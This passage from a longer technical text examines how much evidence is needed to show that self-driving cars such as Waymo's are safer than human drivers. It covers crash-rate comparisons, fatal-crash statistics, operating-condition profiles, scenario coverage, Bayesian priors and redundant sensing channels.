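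That zero could still change, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of one crash that might be added. In June 2026, an SUV travelling at high speed in Scottsdale hit a Waymo waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Adding one such crash would barely change the comparison.

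Other drivers seem to cause many of the crashes that remain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that it classed as serious, using a much wider definition than the hub's. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. The hub's figures fit this. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

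Kalra and Paddock considered injury comparisons impractical unless the car was at least about 25% safer than human drivers. Waymo's improvement is far larger, so Waymo could show a difference with far fewer miles.

### The IIHS study

IIHS started from federal crash reports, as Waymo does, but used a different method to make them comparable with police records. Until June 2025, companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

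They began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened on private property, happened under manual control, were not really crashes, or had no usable description (two incidents), which left 736. They judged that a person would certainly or possibly have reported 159 of these, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo without a human driver.

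Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind in two-vehicle crashes 40% less often, although the interval just includes no difference. These crashes are relevant because a robotaxi's caution could make them more common.

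Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher according to the paper, or 4% according to IIHS's press release. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about 560,000 miles. The exact interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high.

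San Francisco's smaller improvement may be partly due to the data on human drivers. Waymo notes that California's police records miss many crashes with only property damage, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

The result depended heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a person would have reported. If they had counted only the 25 that a person would certainly have reported, Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human one. If they had counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents, its rate would have been 83% above it. The two rates would have been equal if Waymo had had about 203 reportable crashes, which would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139.

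That is unlikely. Across all companies, the federal reports mention police involvement in 16% of the incidents the researchers dismissed, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the ones they considered reportable. Adding 16% of Waymo's dismissed incidents would still leave its rate about 44% below the human rate.

The study could not assess any company except Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Cruise had 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes, but nobody outside the company can say over how many miles they happened. Teoh and colleagues also criticise the federal database for duplicate records, vague or blacked-out descriptions, and an injury scale that differs from the one police use. They want companies to report miles by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised driving. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system cannot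 support continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion. As the number of crashes grows, it will soon be impossible to read every description by hand.

A rule change in June 2025 set a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting crashes, which removed many trivial incidents from the data. Teoh and colleagues regard this as an improvement. But a company must still report damage below the threshold if its car struck another vehicle or an object, but not if another vehicle struck its car. Waymo says no data on human drivers follow such a rule, and it has stopped comparing its minor crashes with theirs.

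### Objections to the comparison

Liu complained that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, whereas people also use highways. Excluding freeways from the human figures partly corrects for this, but the result then doesn't cover freeways. The mix of ordinary streets may still differ. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars drove more on slow streets, where crashes do less harm. Waymo's weighting by location should correct for some of that, but IIHS made no such correction.

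Differences in time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than humans do, the comparison understates its safety. Neither study could check this, because the mileage data for human drivers do not distinguish between day and night.

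According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Carol Flannagan, a transportation researcher at the University of Michigan, thought the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. This is a good argument for injuries of any severity, since even Atlanta had a statistically significant reduction of 86% by March 2026. But Atlanta adds almost no evidence about serious injuries yet. Waymo had none there in 5.4 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 over that distance, so a car as safe as a human driver would have a 30% chance of having none. None of the cities has much snow, so the record doesn't show how the cars drive in it.

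Much of the distrust concerns the source of the data. Liu said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lack the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. Anyone can match its list of crashes with the federal reports and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study, published half a year after Liu's remark, is an outside analysis, but it also relies on Waymo's mileage and on descriptions the companies wrote. An error in the mileage is unlikely to explain the result for serious injuries, because Waymo would need to have overstated its miles more than sixfold.

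It is also unclear whether the low injury rates come from better driving or from emptier cars. Koopman noted that robotaxis in California drive about half of their miles without passengers. He estimates that a robotaxi carries an average of 0.5 people and an ordinary taxi 1.5, so he would expect only a third as much harm to robotaxi occupants even if both drove equally well. IIHS found a similar effect in reportable Waymo crashes: 81% caused only property damage when the car was empty, compared with 55% when someone was inside.

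But empty seats cannot explain the reduction in airbag crashes, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anybody is in the car. Empty seats also cannot explain why Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, because they do not protect people outside the car.

Cummings objected that Waymo's safety also depends on remote staff who help the cars in difficult situations. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. Waymo answers that an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice, but the audit does not measure how much the staff contribute. The crash rates therefore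 measure the cars and their remote support together. If Waymo gave each employee many more cars to look after, the miles already driven would again be evidence about a different system.

Even a perfect comparison with human drivers would not show whether the cars are safe enough. Teoh and colleagues stress that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a sober, attentive driver.

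### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, but the IIHS data allow one. In Waymo's areas, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over the 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. This estimate is rough because the human-driver figures end in 2024 and give no extra weight to the streets where Waymo drives most.

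The national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles would give only three deaths, but it counts each death once, even if several vehicles were in the crash. The usual count for Waymo includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so a comparable human figure has to count each vehicle in a fatal crash.

Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 127 million miles, and says that they were not directly responsible for either. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo was hit in a seven-car crash. The second was in Tempe, near Phoenix, that September. Boing Boing (2025) reports that an empty Waymo was waiting for a pedestrian during a right turn when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

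A third fatal crash, in Dallas in August 2026, is outside the areas and dates the hub covers. According to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, another vehicle hit a man who was crossing the street and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, adds that the empty Waymo had already slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour. Police said nobody was at fault.

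A fair comparison has to include the crashes Waymo did not cause, because the human figures do not show which crashes the drivers caused. Leaving out such crashes for Waymo alone would make its record look better.

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give an exact interval of 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The human rate of 2.2 lies inside it, so the cars could be far safer than human drivers or no safer. Cars with the human rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes in that distance about 6% of the time. If a third has happened within the hub's areas and dates, the relevant chance is that of three or fewer, which is 15%. If there had been none, the chance would have been 0.25%, and Waymo could have claimed a clear improvement. A single crash can therefore change the conclusion until the count is much larger.

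At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo's vehicles were in two, a difference too small to be evidence that they are safer or more dangerous. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, drew attention to a less favourable comparison. Waymo had one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. However, the first figure counts crashes that involved a Waymo, and the second counts deaths in all traffic. Raifman and Victor both agreed that Waymo had not driven far enough for clear conclusions.

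Waymo's record gives some reason for caution about inferring that a car with 95% fewer serious crashes must also have far fewer fatal ones. By the hub's definition, both of Waymo's fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones. Among human drivers, roughly one in ten serious crashes is fatal, and at that rate, two or more out of three would be fatal less than 3% of the time. The numbers are tiny, and anyone who looks for odd patterns after the event will find some. Still, the three crashes do not support the assumption that deaths fall at the same rate as serious injuries.

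Liu had suggested that one reason robotaxi crashes might be deadlier is that passengers may not wear seat belts. That cannot explain these two deaths, since both cars were empty.

The safer the cars are, the fewer miles are needed to show that they are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If they are in half as many per mile, about 900 million miles would give an 80% chance of showing an improvement at 95% confidence. If they are in 80% fewer, just under 300 million would be enough. Waymo says it will test fatal crashes separately once a calculation made in advance indicates that it has enough miles. That is better than checking after every release and stopping at the first favourable result.

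Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. At its June 2026 pace, Waymo would need a little over eight more years to reach that total, and by then most of the miles it has driven so far would be evidence about software it no longer uses.

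## When the odds depend on the conditions

A mile on a wet city street at night is much more dangerous than one on an empty motorway at noon, but a simple count of miles treats them as equally risky. Where and when a fleet drives determines how many of its miles carry each level of risk.

The count can still be valid despite these differences. Suppose a bag contains some loaded dice, and a tester draws a die at random for each roll and then puts it back. The probability of a six is then the same on every roll, equal to the average over all the dice in the bag, and the earlier formulas apply. But the results would be misleading for a bag with more loaded dice. For a car, the contents of the bag correspond to the operational profile, so counting miles works only if the profile in the test matches the profile in later use.

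### Motorway tests and city use

Suppose a car has one crash per 200 million miles on motorways and one per 10 million miles in cities. Its developer does 90% of the test driving on motorways. The crash rate in the test, per million miles, is:

0.9/200 + 0.1/10 = 0.0145

That is one crash per 69 million miles. Customers then drive half of their miles in cities:

0.5/200 + 0.5/10 = 0.0525

They have one crash per 19 million miles, about 3.6 times the tested rate, although the car is the same. More test miles with the same mix of conditions would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise.

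A tester who knows both profiles can calculate the worst case. The share of city driving grows fivefold, from 10% to 50%, so the overall crash rate can grow at most fivefold, which would happen if all crashes occurred in cities. Requiring five times as many crash-free miles would cover that case. But if a condition makes up 0.01% of the test and 1% of later use, the factor is 100. If the test leaves the condition out altogether, the factor has no upper limit.

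Developers try to limit the problem by declaring an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which they intend a car to drive. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a domain does not specify how often each condition occurs. Two fleets can both stay within a domain that includes motorways and cities and still have very different crash rates, depending on how much they drive in each. Waymo partly allows for this by weighting human crash rates by where its cars drive, but that does not show how its cars would perform in a different mix of conditions.

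Zhao and colleagues still consider a constant failure probability a useful approximation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) limits its statistical results to periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. Under that limit, a move to a new city ends the period over which results can be pooled, just as a new software version does.

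Miles driven before a change in conditions can still count as evidence afterwards. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much evidence they provide when a car that has driven through autumn and winter continues on the same roads in spring and summer. In their example, adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so an assessor is 90% sure that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. The assessor wants to show that it fails in at most one summer scenario out of 1,000.

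A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car has already completed 200 summer scenarios, the thousand winter ones raise the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving adds little, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is worse. This is a favourable case, since summer conditions are probably easier than winter ones.

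### Hills with the sun ahead

An average can hide a dangerous combination of conditions. In his Foretellix post, Hollander imagined a car that leaves its lane ten times as often on hilly roads with the sun ahead. If it normally leaves its lane in 1% of miles, and those conditions make up 2% of its driving, the average rate is 1.18%, which would hardly worry anyone.

But some crashes happen only when two cars leave their lanes at once. A car in the right lane drifts left while a car in the left lane drifts right, and neither driver reacts quickly enough. If both cars have this weakness and their departures are otherwise independent, a double departure is 10 × 10 = 100 times as likely on the sunny hills as elsewhere. These hills would then account for two thirds of all double departures, despite making up only 2% of the miles. Cars side by side face the same hill and the same sun, so a tester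 who squared the average rate of 1.18% would predict fewer than half of the double departures that occur.

An engineer who suspects that hills and sun affect the odds of a departure can check this easily. Hollander suggested dividing driving conditions into a fixed table of regions, for example by hilly or flat roads, sun ahead or not, and low, medium or high speed. The engineer then counts departures separately in each of the 12 regions.

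The table doesn't help with regions that nobody thought to list. Nobody had listed the combination that triggered the router's bug either, but one corrupted packet revealed it. A single lane departure on a sunny hill doesn't reveal a fault, because it looks just like an acceptable departure elsewhere. Only the frequency of departures is wrong, and someone has to group the sunny-hill miles together and count the departures to notice it.

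Hollander suggested recording every departure with its circumstances and having a program search for the circumstances associated with high departure rates. He warned that this takes many samples. Suppose the records contain ten yes-or-no features for each mile. A region can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, regions. Testing each at the 5% level could produce up to 3,000 false alarms on average.

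With a threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely, the program needs about 180 miles on the sunny hills to find them reliably, instead of the 60 or so it would need if the engineer had suspected them from the start. Sunny hills make up 2% of the driving, so this takes 9,000 miles in total. That is practical for lane departures, but an event that normally happens once in a million miles would require 90 million miles.

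The search also depends on what the records contain. If nobody recorded the position of the sun, the program cannot find the region, no matter how many miles the records cover. Hollander called finding such regions an open research problem and noted that engineers would have to repeat the search for every release.

### A separate failure probability for each condition

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, gives each operating condition its own accident probability, whereas earlier Bayesian models used one for all miles. He treats both these probabilities and the share of driving in each condition as uncertain. As in other Bayesian methods, he starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution representing what an assessor believes before the trials, and updates it with the results.

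A beta distribution describes the belief about the accident probability in one condition. Its two parameters work like counts of accidents and clean miles, meaning miles without an accident. With parameters 2 and 299, the average accident probability is 2/301 per mile, or 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles. Each new accident in that condition adds 1 to the first parameter, and each clean mile adds 1 to the second.

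A Dirichlet distribution describes the belief about the shares. It has one parameter per condition, and every mile adds 1 to the parameter of the condition in which the car drove it, with or without an accident. If wᵢ is the share of condition i and pᵢ its accident probability, the overall accident probability is:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Popov's main example has five conditions, and five identical cars each drive 100 miles without an accident. The table shows how the estimates change. The formula gives the overall averages in the last row.

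| Condition | Share before | Accidents per 1,000 miles before | Clean miles driven | Share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.6 | 127 | 22.8% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5 | 123 | 22.2% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.3 | 109 | 24.8% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.0 | 76 | 17.7% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 65 | 12.5% | 2.1 |
| Overall | 100% | 2.29 | 500 | 100% | 2.45 |

The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, but the overall estimate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles because the cars spent far more time than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous one. By Popov's calculation, the probability that the overall rate is at most 2 per 1,000 miles falls from 41% to 36%. With the same prior and the same 500 accident-free miles, a model with a single accident probability raises the chance of meeting that limit to 56%.

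In his 2026 keynote *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov explained that accident-free driving improves the estimate for each condition, but the profile cannot improve everywhere, because increasing one condition's share reduces another's. The effect is strongest if a condition that engineers tested little because it seemed rare turns out to be common.

The result assumes that the 500 miles are evidence of how customers will use the cars. If the developer had chosen difficult conditions on purpose, those miles would not be evidence of later use. The overall estimate would then use the original shares and fall to 1.95 accidents per 1,000 miles, as expected after accident-free driving.

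It also depends on how firmly the assessor believes in the original shares. In the example, that belief has the weight of only 100 miles, so 500 new miles easily outweigh it. If it had the weight of 10,000 miles, the overall estimate would fall to 1.98. The model probably also changes the shares too quickly, because it treats the condition on each mile as an independent draw, whereas a car that starts a mile in rain will usually finish the next one in rain. Popov suggests modelling each trip as a path through the conditions instead.

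He also acknowledges that the accident probabilities in different conditions may not be independent. The same software fault can cause accidents in both rain and fog, so accident-free miles in rain are some evidence about fog. His model leaves this evidence out. A model with a single accident probability has the opposite flaw, because each mile counts as if the car had driven it in every condition. The right degree of dependence is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody has yet shown how to choose it for a real car.

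All the numbers are invented, and the accident rates, a few per 1,000 miles, are far higher than those of real robotaxis. Popov found no public data with both miles and accidents for each condition. He also tried a version with two accidents, but the published figures for the single-probability model are the same as in the version with none. This must be an error, because the prior predicts only about 1.1 accidents in 500 miles, so two should make the estimate worse. The version without accidents is enough to support his main point. That point also applies to conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a few stated beliefs rather than a complete prior.

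A fleet's average can also be wrong for an individual car. One car in the example drove 7 of its 100 miles in condition 1, while another drove 45 miles in it. If each keeps to its mix of conditions, the updated estimates give 1.8 accidents per 1,000 miles for the first car and 3.2 for the second. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, therefore proposes that each car estimate its profile from its own miles and the accident probabilities from the whole fleet's data. A company could then warn or recall only the cars that drive in conditions for which its safety claim fails.

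### What separate claims cost

Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and roadworks, can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. To show that a car leaves its lane in at most 1% of miles in each combination, a tester needs 299 miles without a lane departure in every one, or about 306,000 miles in total. Showing that the death rate in each combination is no higher than the US rate for 2025 takes about 279 billion miles without a death. Being 95% sure of all 1,024 claims at once, rather than of each separately, takes 3.3 times as many miles.

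Even these totals assume that the tester can divide the miles evenly among the combinations of conditions. On public roads, the rarest combination determines how long the test takes. If it occurs in one mile out of 100,000, collecting 299 such miles takes about 30 million miles of ordinary driving.

A tester needs separate claims for different conditions only if the result has to hold for any mix of them. If the mix is fixed, a rare combination affects the average only in proportion to its share, and one limit on the average is enough. But Popov warns that a developer who has to meet only an average will be tempted to concentrate on common conditions and neglect rare ones. He compares this to the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose sea wall was too low because risk assessors considered an extreme tsunami very unlikely.

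The tester could drive fewer miles by assuming that each condition multiplies the risk by its own factor, whatever the other conditions are. The tester would then need to estimate only ten factors and a base rate instead of 1,024 separate rates. But that assumption would miss cases such as Hollander's if hills and low sun are dangerous only together.

Encountering every combination of conditions even once is hard. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, analysed 1,104 hours of city driving in the CARLA simulator. They cut the drives into 113,767 segments and sorted these by features such as road type, traffic, weather and the car's manoeuvre. Some features exclude one another, which left about 5,000 possible combinations. The drives covered only 26% of them, leaving 3,702 unseen.

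When Schallau and colleagues ignored weather and time of day, three quarters of the segments fell into 15 classes. The maps kept some other classes from appearing at all. For example, the only junction with a yield sign was on a small side road, so the simulator never produced a yield sign in heavy traffic.

The 1,104 hours also contain less variety than one might expect. They come from 100 five-minute simulations, each of which Schallau and colleagues analysed once from every car's viewpoint. All the cars in a simulation shared one map, time of day and kind of weather, so these conditions were drawn independently only 100 times.

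A tester can raise coverage by using broader classes. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives an extreme case in which two categories, motorway and non-motorway driving, can yield full coverage. Zhao and colleagues add that even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because it shows which situations a tester has tried and not how often the car will fail in use. Many faults have little effect on how often a system fails. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the bugs would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average.

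### Has every type of scenario occurred yet?

The fixed tables and classes above all depend on someone having thought of the right conditions. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, a study led from the Technical University of Munich, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) asked how much recorded driving it takes to be confident that no type of scenario is missing. They treated this as a coupon collector problem in which the coupons are scenario types that occur with unequal probabilities, such as lane changes and emergency braking.

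Their method starts with a list of known types and the frequency of each in the recordings. They add a hypothetical type with a small probability and scale down the others so that the probabilities still sum to 1. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has come up, including the hypothetical one, and repeats this many times. This gives the number of scenarios after which, say, 99% of the simulated collections are complete. If the real recordings contain more scenarios than that and no new type has appeared, Hauer and colleagues consider the list complete, apart from types rarer than the hypothetical one.

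One of their invented examples has 45 types of motorway scenario, found in 50,000 recorded scenarios. If the hypothetical type has a probability of one in 10,000, the collection needs 46,561 scenarios for 99% confidence, so the 50,000 are enough. If its probability is one in 100,000, the collection needs 512,982, and the developer has to keep recording.

The simulation is hardly necessary in such cases, because the rarest type is usually the last to appear, so waiting for all the types takes nearly as long as waiting for that one. The formula for a zero-failure test at 99% confidence, 4.6/p, gives about 46,000 and 460,000 scenarios. The larger simulated figure is probably a mistake, since the study's two city-driving examples, which include the same hypothetical type, gave 460,993 and 458,658.

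Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types does not seem to matter. For a hypothetical type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios, and at 95% confidence, the required number of scenarios was 2,991 with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, which used drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes into categories, and the required number of scenes rose from 3,853 with 64 categories to 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253.

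The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because in both the required number depends mainly on the rarest type. Finer categories are rarer, and a category that occurs only once among the 9,841 scenes used for training has an estimated probability of about one in 10,000. By the rule of three, seeing it again takes about 30,000 scenes, which explains the jump. When Roßberg and colleagues lowered the probability of the hypothetical type to one in 100,000, making it the rarest again, all three catalogues needed about 300,000 scenes. They had balanced their data to contain about as many lane changes in each direction as scenes without one, so their category frequencies are not those of real motorway traffic.

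A list can also meet the criterion and still miss many rare types at once. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown types, each with a probability of one in a million. A list that passes the test for types with a probability of one in 10,000 could lack all of them, and one in every 1,000 scenarios on the road would then be of an unlisted type. Even with a complete list, the developer would know only what to test. Hauer and colleagues leave open how many trials each type needs.

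Their calculation assumes independent samples from the traffic in which the car will drive. They point out that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur mainly in the mountains.

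## Earlier evidence and redundant channels as ways to need fewer trials

By the time a new car reaches public roads, its developer has run it in simulation, inspected parts of its code and probably built similar cars before. The zero-failure test doesn't use any of this evidence, but Bayesian methods can include it in a prior. Engineers can also give a car two separate channels, either of which can prevent a crash, and test each one against a much easier target. Both approaches can reduce the driving needed by hundreds of millions of miles, but somebody has to justify the prior, or show that the channels are separate, without driving those miles.

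### Updating a prior

In Wald's test of the good and the bad car, each clean mile counted in the good car's favour by a factor of 1.1. By Bayes' rule, each clean mile also multiplies the odds that the car is good by 1.1. An assessor who starts from even odds is 95% sure after 31 clean miles, the same number as in Wald's test. One who starts 90% sure that the car is good reaches 95% after 8 miles, and one who starts only 10% sure needs 54.

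A real car could have any failure probability p, so the prior is a curve f(p) instead of two numbers. After n clean trials, the updated curve is proportional to f(p)(1 − p)ⁿ. The factor (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks fastest where p is large, so clean trials gradually rule out high failure probabilities.

When a test produces no failures, the choice between two supposedly neutral priors can change the required distance by about 100 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) compares two such priors. A uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every failure probability from 0 to 1, leads to almost the same answer as RAND's calculation, with a difference of one mile out of 275 million. The Jeffreys prior, which regulatory guidance suggests for such cases, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and requires only about 176 million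 miles without a death. The choice matters less when a test produces many failures, because the data soon outweigh the prior.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on software reliability at City University in London, calculated what a long clean record says about the future if the assessor knew almost nothing beforehand. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, and let the prior give equal weight to all rates. After t hours without a failure, the updated curve for λ is te^(−λt). A system with rate λ survives another s hours with probability e^(−λs). Averaging this over the updated curve gives:

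P(no failure in the next s hours) = t/(t + s)

Littlewood (2000) wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a system that has run for some time without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing. For a 95% chance of getting through a given period without failure, the system must already have run without failure for 19 times that period.

A car that has driven 275 million miles without a death therefore has about an even chance of driving the next 275 million without one. This is compatible with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. A second clean run would have only a 5% chance if the car's rate equaled the human rate, but would be almost certain if its rate were near zero. The record doesn't show which case is true, and the even chance is an average over the possible rates.

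### Taking the worst prior that fits the evidence

An assessor can rarely justify a whole prior distribution, but might be able to justify a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the developers have met their target". Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only a few such beliefs. The method then searches all the priors consistent with these beliefs for the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

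In their main example, the developers aim for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, with a death rate ε of 1.09 per 10 billion miles. The assessor has an initial confidence θ that they have succeeded, and wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, whose death rate p is 1.09 per 100 million miles. If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior is very simple. It gives probability θ to a car exactly at the target, and the rest to a car only just worse than human drivers, because that is the unsafe car most likely to get through the test. This is the problem of the good and bad cars again, with new numbers. The required distance is:

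n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε)

| Initial confidence that the car meets its target | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |
| RAND's calculation, without a prior | 275 million |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs a quarter of RAND's distance. At 95%, the last step in the table, the assessor already has the required confidence and needs no driving, so a small and debatable change in the initial belief can replace the whole test. No amount of failure-free driving can show that the car is better than its target, because the stated beliefs give no reason to expect that.

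The method requires many more miles after a death. The worst prior then gives the safe car the lowest death rate that the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in a quadrillion miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anybody, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not the safe one. If a car with 90% initial confidence passes after 69 million miles and then kills someone, it needs nearly 1.5 billion further miles without a death to regain 95% confidence. The standard test that allows one death takes 435 million miles in total. Waymo's cars had already been in two fatal crashes within their first 127 million miles, so the savings in the table would be of little use to the company.

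Zhao and colleagues also compare their results after one death with RAND's method, but the comparison makes their own method look worse than it should. For a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, they list 3.88 billion miles for conservative Bayesian inference and 243 million for RAND's method. Driving 243 million miles would only show that the car is safer than human drivers. To support the stricter 0.412 limit, the standard calculation requires 4.74/p miles, where p is the limit in deaths per mile, or about 1.15 billion miles.

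They expect the method to be most useful where the requirements are less extreme, such as for vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. If an assessor is 90% confident that such a vehicle fails in at most one mile out of 10,000, about 830 miles without a failure are enough to support a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles. The standard test requires 2,995 miles.

### Where the initial confidence could come from

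To establish with 90% confidence by driving alone that a car kills at most 1.09 people per 10 billion miles, a fleet would have to cover about 21 billion miles without a death, so other kinds of evidence are needed. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation and, above all, verifying a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and doesn't use machine learning. They admit that nobody has yet found a way to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from automated cars.

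The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the experts assessing it had evidence from the development process, extensive testing and the largest automated analysis of program code attempted until then. But the analysis could not handle some of the more complex code, and the tests did not represent real demands. The experts agreed by informal judgement that the evidence supported a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, and a reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that this was enough. Littlewood warned that it is hard to say how much one kind of evidence adds to another.

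Assessors can at least make their judgement systematically. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* recommends formal methods for questioning experts, such as asking how much various failures would surprise them. If the experts still disagree, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each defensible value. The table above shows how much the results can differ.

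The same work shows that incomplete records can mislead an assessor. In its example, a monitor that watches the driving software can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. Suppose the assessor believes that the monitor cannot be perfect, but has not ruled out that one of these kinds of failure is impossible. If the monitor then misses a danger, the worst prior is one in which every sufficiently reliable monitor fails only by intervening needlessly. The miss rules out all such monitors, so the assessor's confidence falls to zero and no number of clean runs can restore it. If the records show only that a failure occurred, and not which kind, an assessor of the same monitor with the same history will regain 95% confidence after a finite number of clean runs. The less detailed record leads to a more optimistic conclusion, even though both assessors used the worst prior.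 Confidence can recover in both cases if the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each kind of failure.

A prior for a single failure probability also ignores differences between driving conditions, a weakness that Popov criticised. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses this by giving machine-learning components a separate failure probability in each situation.

Developers can also manage with a weaker prior if they predict only the near future. Bishop and others proposed "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company releases its cars in stages and uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a minimum chance of driving a limited further distance without a failure. This keeps the risk small at first, and each stage without a failure supports a longer prediction. But during the early stages, the case that people on the road are safe still depends mainly on the prior.

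### Two channels that have to fail together

Redundancy can reduce testing even when there is no earlier evidence. The best-known version of this argument for cars comes from engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out rules for safe distances, right of way and hidden pedestrians, and proves that no collisions can occur if all road users follow them. A car programmed with these rules may still crash if it overlooks an object, misjudges a distance or misreads a traffic light, so its sensing has to be extremely reliable.

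Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, proposed meeting this requirement with two independent sensing channels. One uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Each has to be good enough to drive the car alone. Human drivers cause an injury about once in 50,000 hours, and Weast wants a dangerous sensing failure at most once in 10 million hours. If each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with this probability:

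1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

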